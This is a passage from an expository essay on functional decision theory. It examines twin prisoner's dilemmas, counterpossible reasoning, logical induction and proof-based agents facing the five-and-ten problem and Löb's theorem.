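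Suppose that the agent runs a function *d* and imagines running "always cooperate" instead. If her copy still runs *d*, its choice doesn't change, and "always defect" would earn her $1,000 more than "always cooperate", so she gets the causal answer again. To get the cooperative answer, she has to imagine that her copy runs the new function too. That is easy to imagine if one programmer loaded both machines, but if aliens built the copy independently, she has to suppose that they also built something different.

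Replacing *d* is harder still when a predictor has studied *d* and formed an expectation about it without running it. The agent has to imagine this predictor expecting *d* to behave like "always one-box". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she then needs to know how predictions of *d* would change if *d* behaved differently than it actually does, which is the question FDT′ was supposed to avoid. Even in the easy case, she needs to know everywhere *d* runs before she can replace it.

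### Finding the arrows

All of these calculations start from a graph that someone has already drawn. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer an operator, *true*, that could adjust the agent's beliefs to a scenario in which any given mathematical statement holds. She could then ask, for example, how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are unproved statements about numbers.) They don't know how to define this operator, so they require the graph as an input and reuse Pearl's operator. They say that perhaps the largest open problem for FDT is working out the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment.

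*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how an agent following either rival theory could learn what she needs to know. An EDT agent could watch others like her face the same problem and record what they did and what they got. A CDT agent could run a randomized trial, assigning acts to such people in a way no predictor could have foreseen. But an FDT agent would need to know what would happen if a function returned a different output everywhere it runs, and MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain how she could find this out, even in principle. An experimenter could reprogram all the machines at once, but that would replace the function, as in FDT′. She would also have to know in advance which machines to reprogram, which is much of what she wanted to learn from the experiment.

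A predictor's track record doesn't settle where the arrows in the agent's graph go either. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and that the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this sees no dependence between the prediction and her function, so she takes both boxes. But when they discuss Death, who may look people up in an appointment book, they say that the book's contents depend on the agent's decision procedure if she thinks the book is reliable. The obvious way to reconcile the two verdicts is to say that the book would still have been right if she had chosen differently, and the eye-color predictor wouldn't. But the agent can't use this test to draw the graph, because she needs the graph to work out what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

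A decision problem can be complete for a causal theorist and still leave the FDT agent's graph undetermined. In Joyce's Murder Lesion problem, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0.

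Levinstein and Soares say that an FDT agent can't use the natural graph, which has an arrow from the lesion to her decision, because her decision is her function's output and a lesion can't alter a mathematical fact. They suppose instead that the lesion affects which algorithm controls her body, and that this algorithm sometimes follows FDT and sometimes doesn't. When it follows FDT, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she shoots. They accept that filling in the story differently would make it a different problem, possibly with a different answer.

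Having everyone's source code wouldn't be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize her own algorithm if her opponent's version were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Even a perfect detector of copies would miss the 80% opponent, as well as algorithms that correlate with hers without referring to it. They add that CDT has a milder version of the problem, because an accurate description of a machine includes transistors but no single item called "the agent's act".

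*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* tells the agent to treat her choice as determining every instance of her computation and any other computation that depends on it. Drescher discussed this rule in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). One difficulty is deciding what "depends" means. Suppose the blackmailer's letter is about the trillionth digit of π instead of termites, and the agent loses a million dollars if the digit is even. Once she has the letter, she can infer that the digit is odd if her function returns "pay" and even if it returns "refuse". The digit clearly doesn't depend on what she does. Termites were easy to exclude because they compute nothing, but a digit of π is the output of a computation, just as her copy's choice is. If she treated every output she could infer from her own as depending on it, she would pay.

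She may not need to be sure of the graph, however. Under Levinstein and Soares's general equation, she calculates the value of each act in every graph she considers possible and weights the results by her confidence in each graph. Suppose she gives probability *q* to the graph in which the other player is a copy, and otherwise thinks that his choice is independent of hers. With the dollar payoffs, cooperating gains her $999,000 in the first graph and loses her $1,000 in the second, so she should cooperate if

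*q* × $999,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000

which means *q* > 0.001. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she gains 1 in the first graph and loses 1 in the second, so *q* has to exceed one half. In the dollar version she can therefore be very unsure about the arrow and still know what to do. But she must already have both graphs in mind, and the equation doesn't tell her where to get them or how much to trust each.

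### Mechanised graphs

MacDermott and colleagues clarify what the FDT agent is supposing, though they don't supply the missing method. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how that variable responds to the others. The mechanism of an agent's act is her decision rule. An FDT agent considers her options by intervening on this rule, whereas a CDT agent intervenes on the act itself.

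In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the twin dilemma, two machines compile the same source code into a decision rule. Supposing that the agent's rule were different could mean that the code compiled differently only in her machine, leaving her twin's rule unchanged. It could also mean that the code compiled differently everywhere, which is drawn as an arrow from her rule to her twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call the graph with this arrow *logical-causal*, and FDT agents use it. The graph is drawn from the agent's point of view, so the arrow would run the other way from her twin's.

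FDT combines choosing a rule with using a logical graph, but the two can be separated. An agent who follows "updateless CDT" chooses a rule without updating on what she has seen, but uses the ordinary physical graph.

| | The agent supposes | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | News of her act | One-box | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | A different act | Two-box | Defect |
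| **Updateless CDT** | A different rule in her machine | One-box | Defect |
| **FDT** | A different rule wherever the code runs | One-box | Cooperate |

The third row separates the two problems that Lewis thought were the same, because of how MacDermott and colleagues draw them. In their graph for Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's rule, whereas the twin's rule depends only on the source code. If the predictor had worked from the source code before anyone compiled it, the prediction too would depend only on the source code, and an agent following updateless CDT would take both boxes.

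*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses mechanised graphs to study games and includes a test for some of the arrows. An arrow runs from a mechanism to a player's decision rule if and only if the player's best response depends on that mechanism. The test can only be applied given a description of the game and an assumption about how the players choose. Whether one player's best response depends on another's rule is also a different question from whether both run the same program.

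MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent might not need the logical graph. Under updateless EDT, she conditions on having a given rule rather than on performing a given act. She needs only ordinary probabilities, and she cooperates with her twin. MacDermott and colleagues think this theory differs from FDT only in cases that philosophers regard as poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion, and that it is probably an adequate substitute. It should also handle the cosmic ray problem, since a ray changes what the agent does without changing her rule. But an agent who is certain which rule she has would still have to divide by zero to evaluate any other rule.

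## Supposing something mathematically impossible

An FDT agent avoids dividing by zero because she overwrites her function's output instead of conditioning on it. But the arrows in her graph stand for conditionals, such as "if my function returned 'cooperate', my copy would cooperate too", and the graph is accurate only if these conditionals are true. Suppose her function in fact returns "defect" on today's input. It does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336, so the "if" clause is impossible. Philosophers call such a conditional a counterpossible.

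Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of "if … would" sentences. On this account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and so none in which B is false. The conditional is therefore true whatever B is. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably could not have been fish. On the standard account, "if whales were fish, their behavior would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behavior would be just the same" are both true.

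The same problem arises for the copies. If their function returns "defect", then "if it had returned 'cooperate', my copy would have cooperated too" is true, but so is "if it had returned 'cooperate', my copy would still have defected". An agent who knew that her function defects and put these conditionals into the expected utility formula would get absurd results. Every outcome would come about if her function cooperated, so each of the four cells in the table gets probability 1, and cooperating is worth $1,000,000 + $0 + $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $2,002,000. Defecting is worth only the $1,000 she really gets. If her function cooperates instead, defecting is worth $2,002,000 and cooperating $1,000,000, so the option her function doesn't return looks better in both cases.

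Williamson defends the standard account anyway. *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* attributes the contrary intuition to a heuristic: people judge such a conditional by supposing the "if" clause and asking whether the rest seems right. This usually works but goes wrong with some impossible suppositions. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) sets out the wider charge that people apply heuristics immediately and without reflection, so the wrong answers feel as intuitive as the right ones, and philosophers who trust those intuitions fit their theories to errors.

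An FDT agent uses a heuristic much like this one when she supposes a different output and asks what her copy does. She could accept Williamson's view of English and still use it, since her hypotheticals are only working steps in her reasoning. Schwarz similarly recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about conditionals and tell the agent to suppose that FDT gives a certain output. But they would still have to explain how she should suppose this.

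### What a mathematician supposes

Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good explanation of how to suppose something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians make such suppositions in proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add one. None of the primes divides the result, so there would have to be another prime, which contradicts the supposition. Schwarz observes that mathematicians accept whatever they can derive from the supposition, including a contradiction. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent who supposed things this way would have to accept that if FDT recommended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the second box would be empty, and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

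In the twin dilemma, the function returns 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect". We can prove that it returns 0 by running through its steps. If we also suppose that it returns 1, then 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by a million gives $1,000,000 = $0, so the agent can no longer tell the best outcome from the worst.

Yudkowsky and Soares answered a similar worry before Schwarz published his. They call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory. They add that an FDT agent needs to handle only some impossible suppositions. She needs to know, for example, how a predictor's prediction would change if her function had a different output, and people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. *Contaminated Worlds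 Theory*, a speculative web essay, similarly expresses the hope that FDT needs a narrow enough range of suppositions to avoid the limits that Gödel and Turing found.

The two mathematical examples differ in what the mathematician knows. Nobody has settled the twin prime conjecture, so someone who supposes it false is exploring what may be true. Someone who supposes there is a largest prime knows there isn't one and wants to reach the contradiction. The comparison therefore helps only an agent who hasn't yet worked out what her function returns.

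Computability theory may provide a better precedent, because its practitioners reason about programs they know to be impossible. No program can solve the halting problem, which requires determining, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Yet it seems true that if a program could solve it, a program could also decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid, and false that a program could then decide every truth of arithmetic. *The counterpossibles of science* discusses Matthias Jenny's argument that good practice in this field requires some counterpossibles to be true and others false. It replies that Jenny can appeal to the authority of scientific practice only if the scientists really are reasoning counterfactually from something impossible.

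It is doubtful that reasoning about a machine that solves the halting problem requires supposing something impossible, because a theorist can instead ask what a machine could compute if it were given the answers. An FDT agent could similarly write its payoff as a calculation with a blank wherever its function's output appears, then try each act in the blank. In the twin dilemma, filling both blanks with "cooperate" gives $1,000,000 and filling both with "defect" gives $1,000, with no contradiction. But the agent has to know which parts of the calculation to leave blank. If it leaves a blank only for its own act, it gets the same answer as causal decision theory.

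### Probabilities for an output one has not worked out

Another response is to treat the function's output as unknown. Soares and Fallenstein describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one who can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program outputs. They hoped that a theory of such reasoners would clarify impossible suppositions, but in 2015 they knew of no satisfactory theory.

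The forum post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* uses a small game to argue that these suppositions are about what the agent knows. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. The first player will choose A. Someone tells the second player either that she will inevitably make the same choice as the first player or that the first player will choose A. Both messages are true if she chooses A, and the physical situation differs only in what she hears. But she lets the other player's choice vary with her own if she hears the first message, and holds it fixed if she hears the second.

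She chooses A either way, so the game doesn't show which message she should reason from if they recommend different acts. They would with the twins' payoffs, where an agent who hears only that the choices will match should cooperate, while one who hears only that the other player will cooperate gains $1,000 by defecting. A commenter under the post also objects that guaranteeing a match changes the game by removing some outcomes. The post's argument is most plausible for an agent who knows the rule linking the choices but hasn't worked out either choice.

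*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) presents the leading formal model of logical uncertainty. The paper describes an algorithm that runs a kind of market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so its price serves as a probability. Each day, a theorem prover establishes a few more sentences, and the algorithm sets new prices. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

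Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach coherent probabilities in the limit, and that the algorithm can learn patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. If the distant digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the algorithm learns to give each possible digit a probability of about a tenth. It can also learn that two programs always agree, even if their code looks different. If it kept pricing their outputs differently, a trader could keep profiting from the gap. This helps somewhat with Soares and Fallenstein's question of how an agent could recognize her own algorithm written in another programming language.

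Suppose such an algorithm assigns probability 0.3 to the shared function returning "cooperate", and has learned that the copy runs the same function. Ignoring faults, the probability that both players cooperate is then also 0.3, so the probability that the copy cooperates given that the function returns "cooperate" is 0.3/0.3 = 1. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. This result doesn't depend on the 0.3, and the calculation doesn't require supposing anything known to be impossible.

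Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that conditions on the function's output in this way and call it evidential. This version has some of EDT's difficulties. It would pay the blackmailer whose letter is about a digit of π, and once the theorem prover has proved that the function returns "defect", the agent can no longer evaluate cooperating. Even before that, the market may provide little information about an act the agent never takes. A trader can bet that the copy will cooperate *if* the agent does, but the bet is called off if the agent defects, so a wrong price can last because nobody profits by correcting it. The theorems also describe long-run behavior, but the twin dilemma is played once.

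An agent who has already worked out the output could try to forget it. But she would also have to forget the steps that led to it, or she could immediately work it out again. Logical induction has no rule for deciding how much of the mathematics to forget along with the answer.

### Worlds where the function returns something else

Many philosophers add impossible worlds to the standard account. These are worlds, or at least descriptions of worlds, in which some logical or mathematical falsehood is true. A counterpossible can then be false, because in some of these worlds its "if" clause is true and its "then" clause is false.

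*Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Kocurek 2024) groups accounts of counterpossibles into three families. Similarity accounts rank impossible worlds by how close they are to ours. Grounding accounts extend causal models to include facts that could not have been otherwise, much as an FDT agent's graph does. Counterconventional accounts let the meanings of words vary, so they don't need impossible worlds.

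A similarity account leaves the twin dilemma open until someone supplies the ranking. Suppose that both players actually defect. Here are three worlds in which their shared function returns "cooperate" instead:

| Agent | Copy | What stays as it actually is | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Both machines run the function correctly | $1,000,000 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Only the agent's machine runs it correctly, and the copy's act is unchanged | $0 |
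| Defects | Defects | Both players' acts are unchanged, and neither machine runs it correctly | $1,000 |

If the first world is closest, the copy would have cooperated too, and if the second is closest, it would still have defected. Either ranking avoids making both conditionals true, which improves on the standard account, but appealing to impossible worlds doesn't determine which ranking the agent should use. An FDT agent ranks the first world closest, presumably because a machine's workings explain what it does, so she should hold the workings fixed and let the act change. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a view about what depends on what, and the ranking was supposed to help settle that.

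Schwarz also asks how far the change should spread. We have some idea of how to suppose that a particular event went differently at a particular time, but a function's output has no time or place. If FDT actually returns one act in today's problem and another in a different problem, can the agent change the first and hold the second fixed? If she can't, she may choose an act today because of the advantages of a different act in the other problem.

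Suppose, for example, that in the closest world where her function cooperates with her copy, it cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma. She also expects to play many strangers for the same payoffs, and their choices don't depend on hers. Cooperating gains her $999,000 against the copy but costs her $1,000 against each stranger. With 1,000 strangers, she loses more than she gains, so she defects against her copy too. This seems wrong, since she could cooperate with the copy and defect against the strangers. She needs a ranking of worlds on which the function's output changes for only one input.

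Soares and Fallenstein had asked a more basic version of this question. If a deterministic algorithm breaks the laws of logic to output something it doesn't output, which laws does it break, and what happens to other algorithms? They were not sure the question was even meaningful.

### Are the results still probabilities?

Schwarz also argues that an agent who supposes something impossible may no longer have coherent probabilities. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, since she couldn't compare sums of money if she were unsure whether 0 = 1. But elementary arithmetic implies that her function returns "defect", and she is supposing that it returns "cooperate". She is therefore certain of arithmetic and also certain that one of its consequences is false. Ordinary probability theory rules this out, because whatever follows from a certainty must also be certain.

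This threatens one of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for FDT. Joyce's representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences and conditional judgments satisfy certain axioms maximizes expected utility. The theorem leaves open how the agent should suppose that she performs an act, so it covers both EDT and CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it covers FDT too, because FDT differs from CDT only in how the agent supposes.

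Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent under a supposition, and that she is certain to perform an act on the supposition that she performs it. He thinks FDT may break both conditions. An FDT agent who supposes that FDT refuses to pay a blackmailer mostly imagines never receiving a threat, so in the world she imagines, she usually doesn't refuse anyone.

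In the twin dilemma, only coherence is in doubt, because an agent whose function returns "cooperate" cooperates unless her machine fails. Losing the theorem would leave FDT without a general argument that rational preferences must fit its formula, but it wouldn't show that cooperating is wrong. Schwarz would like to see either a new theorem or a list of which of CDT's preference axioms FDT rejects.

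### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

All of these difficulties arise because the supposition is impossible, and Schwarz doesn't see why it has to be. An agent could suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. There are possible agents who do, so this is an ordinary supposition. Such an agent might not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that matters. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares, without explaining why, assume an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT and hold this fixed in every hypothetical.

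Kocurek distinguishes two ways to understand "my decision algorithm". The phrase is like "the number of planets", which is eight. The number eight could not have been seven, but there could have been seven planets. Likewise, on the *de re* reading, "if my decision algorithm recommended cooperating" is about the particular function the agent actually runs. If that function recommends defecting, the supposition is impossible. On the *de dicto* reading, "my decision algorithm" refers to whatever algorithm the agent would be running in the world she imagines. She could have been running a different one, so the supposition is possible.

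Kocurek is himself a causal decision theorist, but he grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of discussion. He says the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough to get those verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. He also thinks it suits most people better, because they rarely know which algorithm they use. Someone who imagines deciding differently should therefore allow that she might be using a different algorithm.

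The impossible supposition becomes relevant only under an assumption that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the function the agent actually uses and δ̂ whatever function she uses in the world she imagines. Write P(X ‖ Y) for the probability she gives X on the supposition that Y. The assumption is that for any act *a*,

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ recommends *a*) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ recommends *a*) = 1

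Counterfactual Robustness requires the agent to be certain that she would still be running the same function, whatever it recommended. Given this and some modest assumptions, the two readings give the same results. The requirement is strong. Many philosophers who accept impossible worlds hold that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. On that view, an agent who supposes that her algorithm recommends something else should imagine running a different algorithm, which is possible, and not the same algorithm with an impossible output, as Counterfactual Robustness requires.

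Kocurek allows that people may sometimes be certain of their own algorithm. Someone might discover hers after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or be so convinced of a decision theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. Such certainty is more plausible for artificial agents, which may have access to their own source code. His reassurance is therefore limited here, because deterministic programs that can read their code are the clearest examples of exact copies.

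He doesn't test the *de dicto* reading on the twin dilemma, which is harder than the cases he does test. A predictor who had studied a different algorithm would have made a different prediction, but the copy might still have been running the original algorithm. FDT′ had the same difficulty, which also explains why the updateless CDT of MacDermott and colleagues defects against the twin.

The agent can get the cooperative answer by describing her algorithm differently. She can suppose that "the algorithm that my copy and I share" recommended cooperating, and in any world where that is true, both machines run an algorithm that recommends cooperating. But "the algorithm in my machine" describes the same function, and if she supposes that this algorithm recommended cooperating, the copy may still defect. Both suppositions are possible, so she needs a reason to prefer one description to the other.

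Schwarz's Procreation case shows why this matters. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz finds this bizarre. The man can avoid this conclusion by supposing only that *he* is the kind of agent who stays childless, since his father might have been a different kind. But an agent who supposes only that she herself is different also has no reason to imagine a change in a copy that aliens built independently. If she wants to cooperate with that copy but stay childless in Procreation, she needs to explain why the copy's choice should change with hers when the father's shouldn't.

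### Changing what the words mean

For agents who do satisfy Counterfactual Robustness, Kocurek offers a way to make sense of the impossible supposition. He begins with the problem of coherence, which is that an agent who supposes a contradiction, "A and not-A", is then certain of both A and not-A, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek thinks this problem comes from confusing two meanings of "not", the agent's and the theorist's.

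His example is an intuitionistic logician, who doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false, and so may give "A or not-A" a probability below 1. A theorist describing her in classical logic can still say that the probability of A and the probability that A fails to hold add up to 1, as long as he uses his own "not" rather than hers. Similarly, an agent who supposes a contradiction can give probability 1 to "A and not-A" in her own sense of "not", while A together with its classical negation keeps probability 0, so the theorist can still describe her with ordinary, coherent probabilities.

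Kocurek treats supposing the impossible as supposing that one's words have other meanings. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent looks for combinations of a world and an interpretation of her words that make the "if" clause true, and checks whether they also make the "then" clause true. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak have shown that for a simple language of conditionals this approach gives the same logic as the impossible-worlds approach, though the two differ in richer languages.

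The method could apply to the twins as follows. The agent calls her function *f*. It returns "defect" on today's input, but she can reinterpret "*f*" as the name of a function that returns "cooperate" on that input and otherwise behaves as before. If she describes both machines as running *f* and holds that description fixed, both now cooperate. This doesn't contradict arithmetic, which implies only that the *old* function returns "defect". The method also works for a copy on the other side of the universe, because she changes what a word in her description means and doesn't have to imagine either machine being built differently.

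Kocurek doesn't claim to have a complete theory. He admits that the problem lingers, because there are many possible interpretations, people consider only a few reasonable ones, and which ones count as reasonable depends on the context. He also suggests that no single ranking of worlds or graph may suit every case, and that artificial agents could use standard machine learning to learn which ones earn them the most utility in typical situations. He would still prefer an account of how an agent should judge a counterpossible. This learning also requires someone to choose the training situations, and an agent who has played only against strangers may learn nothing about copies.

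The difficulty returns if the agent has two names for one function, calling it *f* in her machine and *g* in her copy's machine. If she reinterprets only "*f*", her copy still defects. She might reply that *f* and *g* are the same function, so whatever she supposes about one she must suppose about the other. The validity of that inference is disputed. Kocurek notes in *On the Substitution of Identicals in Counterfactual Reasoning* that philosophers widely accept swapping two names for the same thing inside a counterfactual, and that the only exceptions proposed in the literature involve impossible suppositions.

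An FDT agent can't allow every swap of one expression for another that refers to the same thing. Her function's output on today's input is "defect". If every such swap were allowed, supposing that the output is "cooperate" would amount to supposing that "defect" is "cooperate", and she would be back to $1,000,000 = $0. She has to swap *f* for *g* but not the function's output for "defect", even though the two expressions in each pair refer to the same thing.

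## Deriving the copy's choice by proof

An agent that reasons by formal proof can swap *f* for *g* if it can prove that they return the same value. But if it could also prove that its own output is "defect", it could make the other swap too, and would again be unable to tell $1,000,000 from $0. Whether such an agent can choose sensibly therefore depends on what it can prove about itself.

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev describes a simple agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. A program called world() runs a second program, agent(), while computing a payoff. The agent has the source code of both. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if agent() returns *a*, then world() returns *u*" and returns the act with the highest payoff it has found.

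The "if" in these sentences is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. An agent can use it without ranking impossible worlds. But if the agent in fact cooperates, every sentence of the form "if the agent defects, then ..." is true, just as every counterpossible is true on the standard account. The misleading ones do no harm as long as the agent can't prove them.

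### The twins, line by line

In the twin dilemma, let A be the agent's output, C the output of the program in the other room, and U the agent's payoff. The agent can prove the following:

1. A = C, because both are the output of one program on one input.
2. If A = cooperate, then C = cooperate (from line 1).
3. If A = cooperate and C = cooperate, then U = $1,000,000 (from the payoff table).
4. If A = cooperate, then U = $1,000,000 (from lines 2 and 3).
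5. If A = defect, then U = $1,000 (by the same steps).

The agent compares the payoffs in lines 4 and 5 and cooperates, and so does its copy.

The proof doesn't depend on what the program returns or how it works. Line 1 replaces the arrow from the shared function to the copy's act, which someone would otherwise have to draw beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein, who call the method proof-based UDT, consider this an advantage, because proving anything about the payoff requires identifying the copies. If the other program is written in a different programming language, line 1 needs a longer proof, but an agent that finds one can continue from line 2.

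A causal decision theorist can accept all five lines of the proof and still defect, because they show what each act logically implies, not what it causes.

### A valid proof of the wrong answer

The method also has a problem that appears even without copies, called the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10. There is an easy proof that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. But if it first proves that it won't take the $10, it can then prove anything about what happens if it does, including that it would get nothing. If it finds the proof that it would get nothing before the easy one, it takes the $5. The proof is still correct, because the agent didn't take the $10.

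One might expect the agent to need some independent reason to believe that it won't take the $10. It doesn't, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In plain words, if a formal system can prove "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the sentence itself. In symbols, with □φ for "φ has a proof",

if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ

Löb showed that a system that proves only truths can prove □φ → φ only for the sentences φ it can prove anyway. An article in the review Inference points out that this is surprising, because for such a system □φ → φ is true for every φ.

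Löb's proof uses a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then φ". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. From this and L, it can prove φ. We are given that if φ has a proof, φ is true, so φ is true. This shows that if L has a proof, then φ, which is L. The system can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves L. It can then check that L has a proof and conclude φ.

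Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, applies the theorem to an agent that tries the possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell it at once whether a sentence has a proof. Suppose it tries $5 first for taking the $5, and $0 first for taking the $10. Then:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5.
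2. Then there is a proof that it doesn't take the $10.
3. So there is a proof that if it takes the $10, it gets $0.
4. The agent tries $0 first, so it keeps that figure for the $10. It keeps $5 for the $5.
5. It therefore takes the $5.

So if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes it. The formal system can prove this implication from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that the agent takes the $5. If the system proves only truths, the agent does take the $5.

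The same can happen to the twins. If their program first looks for proofs that cooperating yields $0 and that defecting yields $1,000, both copies defect, each with a valid proof that it gets nothing if it cooperates. Line 4 is still provable, but the program stops searching before proving it.

A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the story is rigged. In the version it discusses, the agent acts only if it proves one sentence, which includes the claim that taking the $10 pays nothing, so it could never take the $10. The objection is fair to that version, but Benson-Tilsen's agent considers every payoff for both acts and still fails if its search order is bad. With a better order, step 4 doesn't work. It can't work for both acts, because the system would then prove that the agent takes the $5 and that it takes the $10.

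A programmer may not notice that a search order is bad. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives. Someone can give it a valid proof that makes it take 5 instead of 10. He adds that this could also happen by accident. If the program has to do a long calculation before it awards the 10, the genuine proof about the 10 becomes longer, but the spurious one doesn't, because it doesn't involve the calculation. An agent that looks first at acts likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious proof first.

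### Doing what one has proved one won't do

The usual repair comes from Vladimir Nesov, and Slepnev sets it out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent follows three rules in order:

1. If there is a proof that I don't do some act, do that act.
2. For each act, find a payoff that I can prove follows from it.
3. Do the act with the highest payoff.

People call the first rule "playing chicken with the universe", and it keeps the twins from acting on a proof of the wrong payoff. Suppose the system could prove that the agent gets $0 if it cooperates. The system can also prove line 4, and the payoff can't be both $0 and $1,000,000, so the system could prove that the agent doesn't cooperate. The first rule would then make the agent cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, this can't happen, so $1,000,000 is the only payoff it can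 prove for cooperating. By the same argument, $1,000 is the only payoff it can prove for defecting.

Soares and Fallenstein get the same effect with a different search order. Their agent starts with the best payoff on the list and works down, returning the first act it can prove leads to the current payoff. For the twins, it starts with $1,001,000. It could prove that an act pays this much only if it could prove that it doesn't do the act, but finding that proof would make it do the act. So there is no such proof, and the agent moves on to $1,000,000, where it finds line 4 and cooperates. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for his class of agents, the search is guaranteed to work in every situation only if the first payoff the agent tries for each act is at least as high as any it could possibly get.

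This also helps with the blackmail letter about a digit of π. Suppose the agent has the source code of the whole situation, including the blackmailer's rule, and works out how to respond to the letter without adding "the letter has come" to its axioms. Its proof system can calculate the digit, although it can't prove what the copy does, because that would also prove what the agent does. If the digit is odd, the agent can prove that it loses $1,000 if it would pay and nothing if it would refuse, because a refuser gets no letter. If the digit is even, it loses the million whether or not it would pay. The agent therefore has no reason to pay in either case.

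With this repair, the agent can never prove in advance what it will choose, which Benson-Tilsen describes as sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also says it isn't clear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. If the axioms were faulty, the agent might do something terrible merely because it had proved that it wouldn't.

The rule is also hard to adapt to an agent that uses probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any act that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal. Replacing proof with the market prices of logical induction leaves a similar problem, because the agent still has little evidence about an act it never takes. Even if the agent relies on proof instead of probabilities, the second rule fails when some act has no provable payoff, which often happens when chance is involved or the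 players have different payoffs.

The agent also can't use the method to advise someone else. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", where "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. An adviser can prove that the program doesn't return "Medium", and therefore, vacuously, that if it does, it gets 3. The adviser may then recommend "Medium". The first rule doesn't prevent this, because the adviser's proofs don't affect what the program does. Each twin can evaluate their shared program this way because it is running that program, but an outsider who has already worked out the program's output can't.

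Another idea is to ignore an "if" sentence when its shortest proof works by proving that its first part is false. When a reader suggested this, Slepnev replied that someone could defeat the test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* raises a deeper difficulty, using an example based on Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 yields 5. The agent does act 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 yields 10, and otherwise does act 2.

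If there were such a proof, the agent would do act 1. Peano arithmetic could prove this and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do if it is consistent. So the agent does act 2. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that the agent gets 0 if it does act 1. Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems that the agent would have gotten 10 from act 1. Yet Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent avoids act 1, so the first of the three rules would not be triggered.

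### Programs that read each other's code

So far, line 1 has been easy because the players run the same program. Game theorists study a setting in which the programs can differ. Each player submits a program, each program reads the other's source code, and the two outputs determine the payoffs. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

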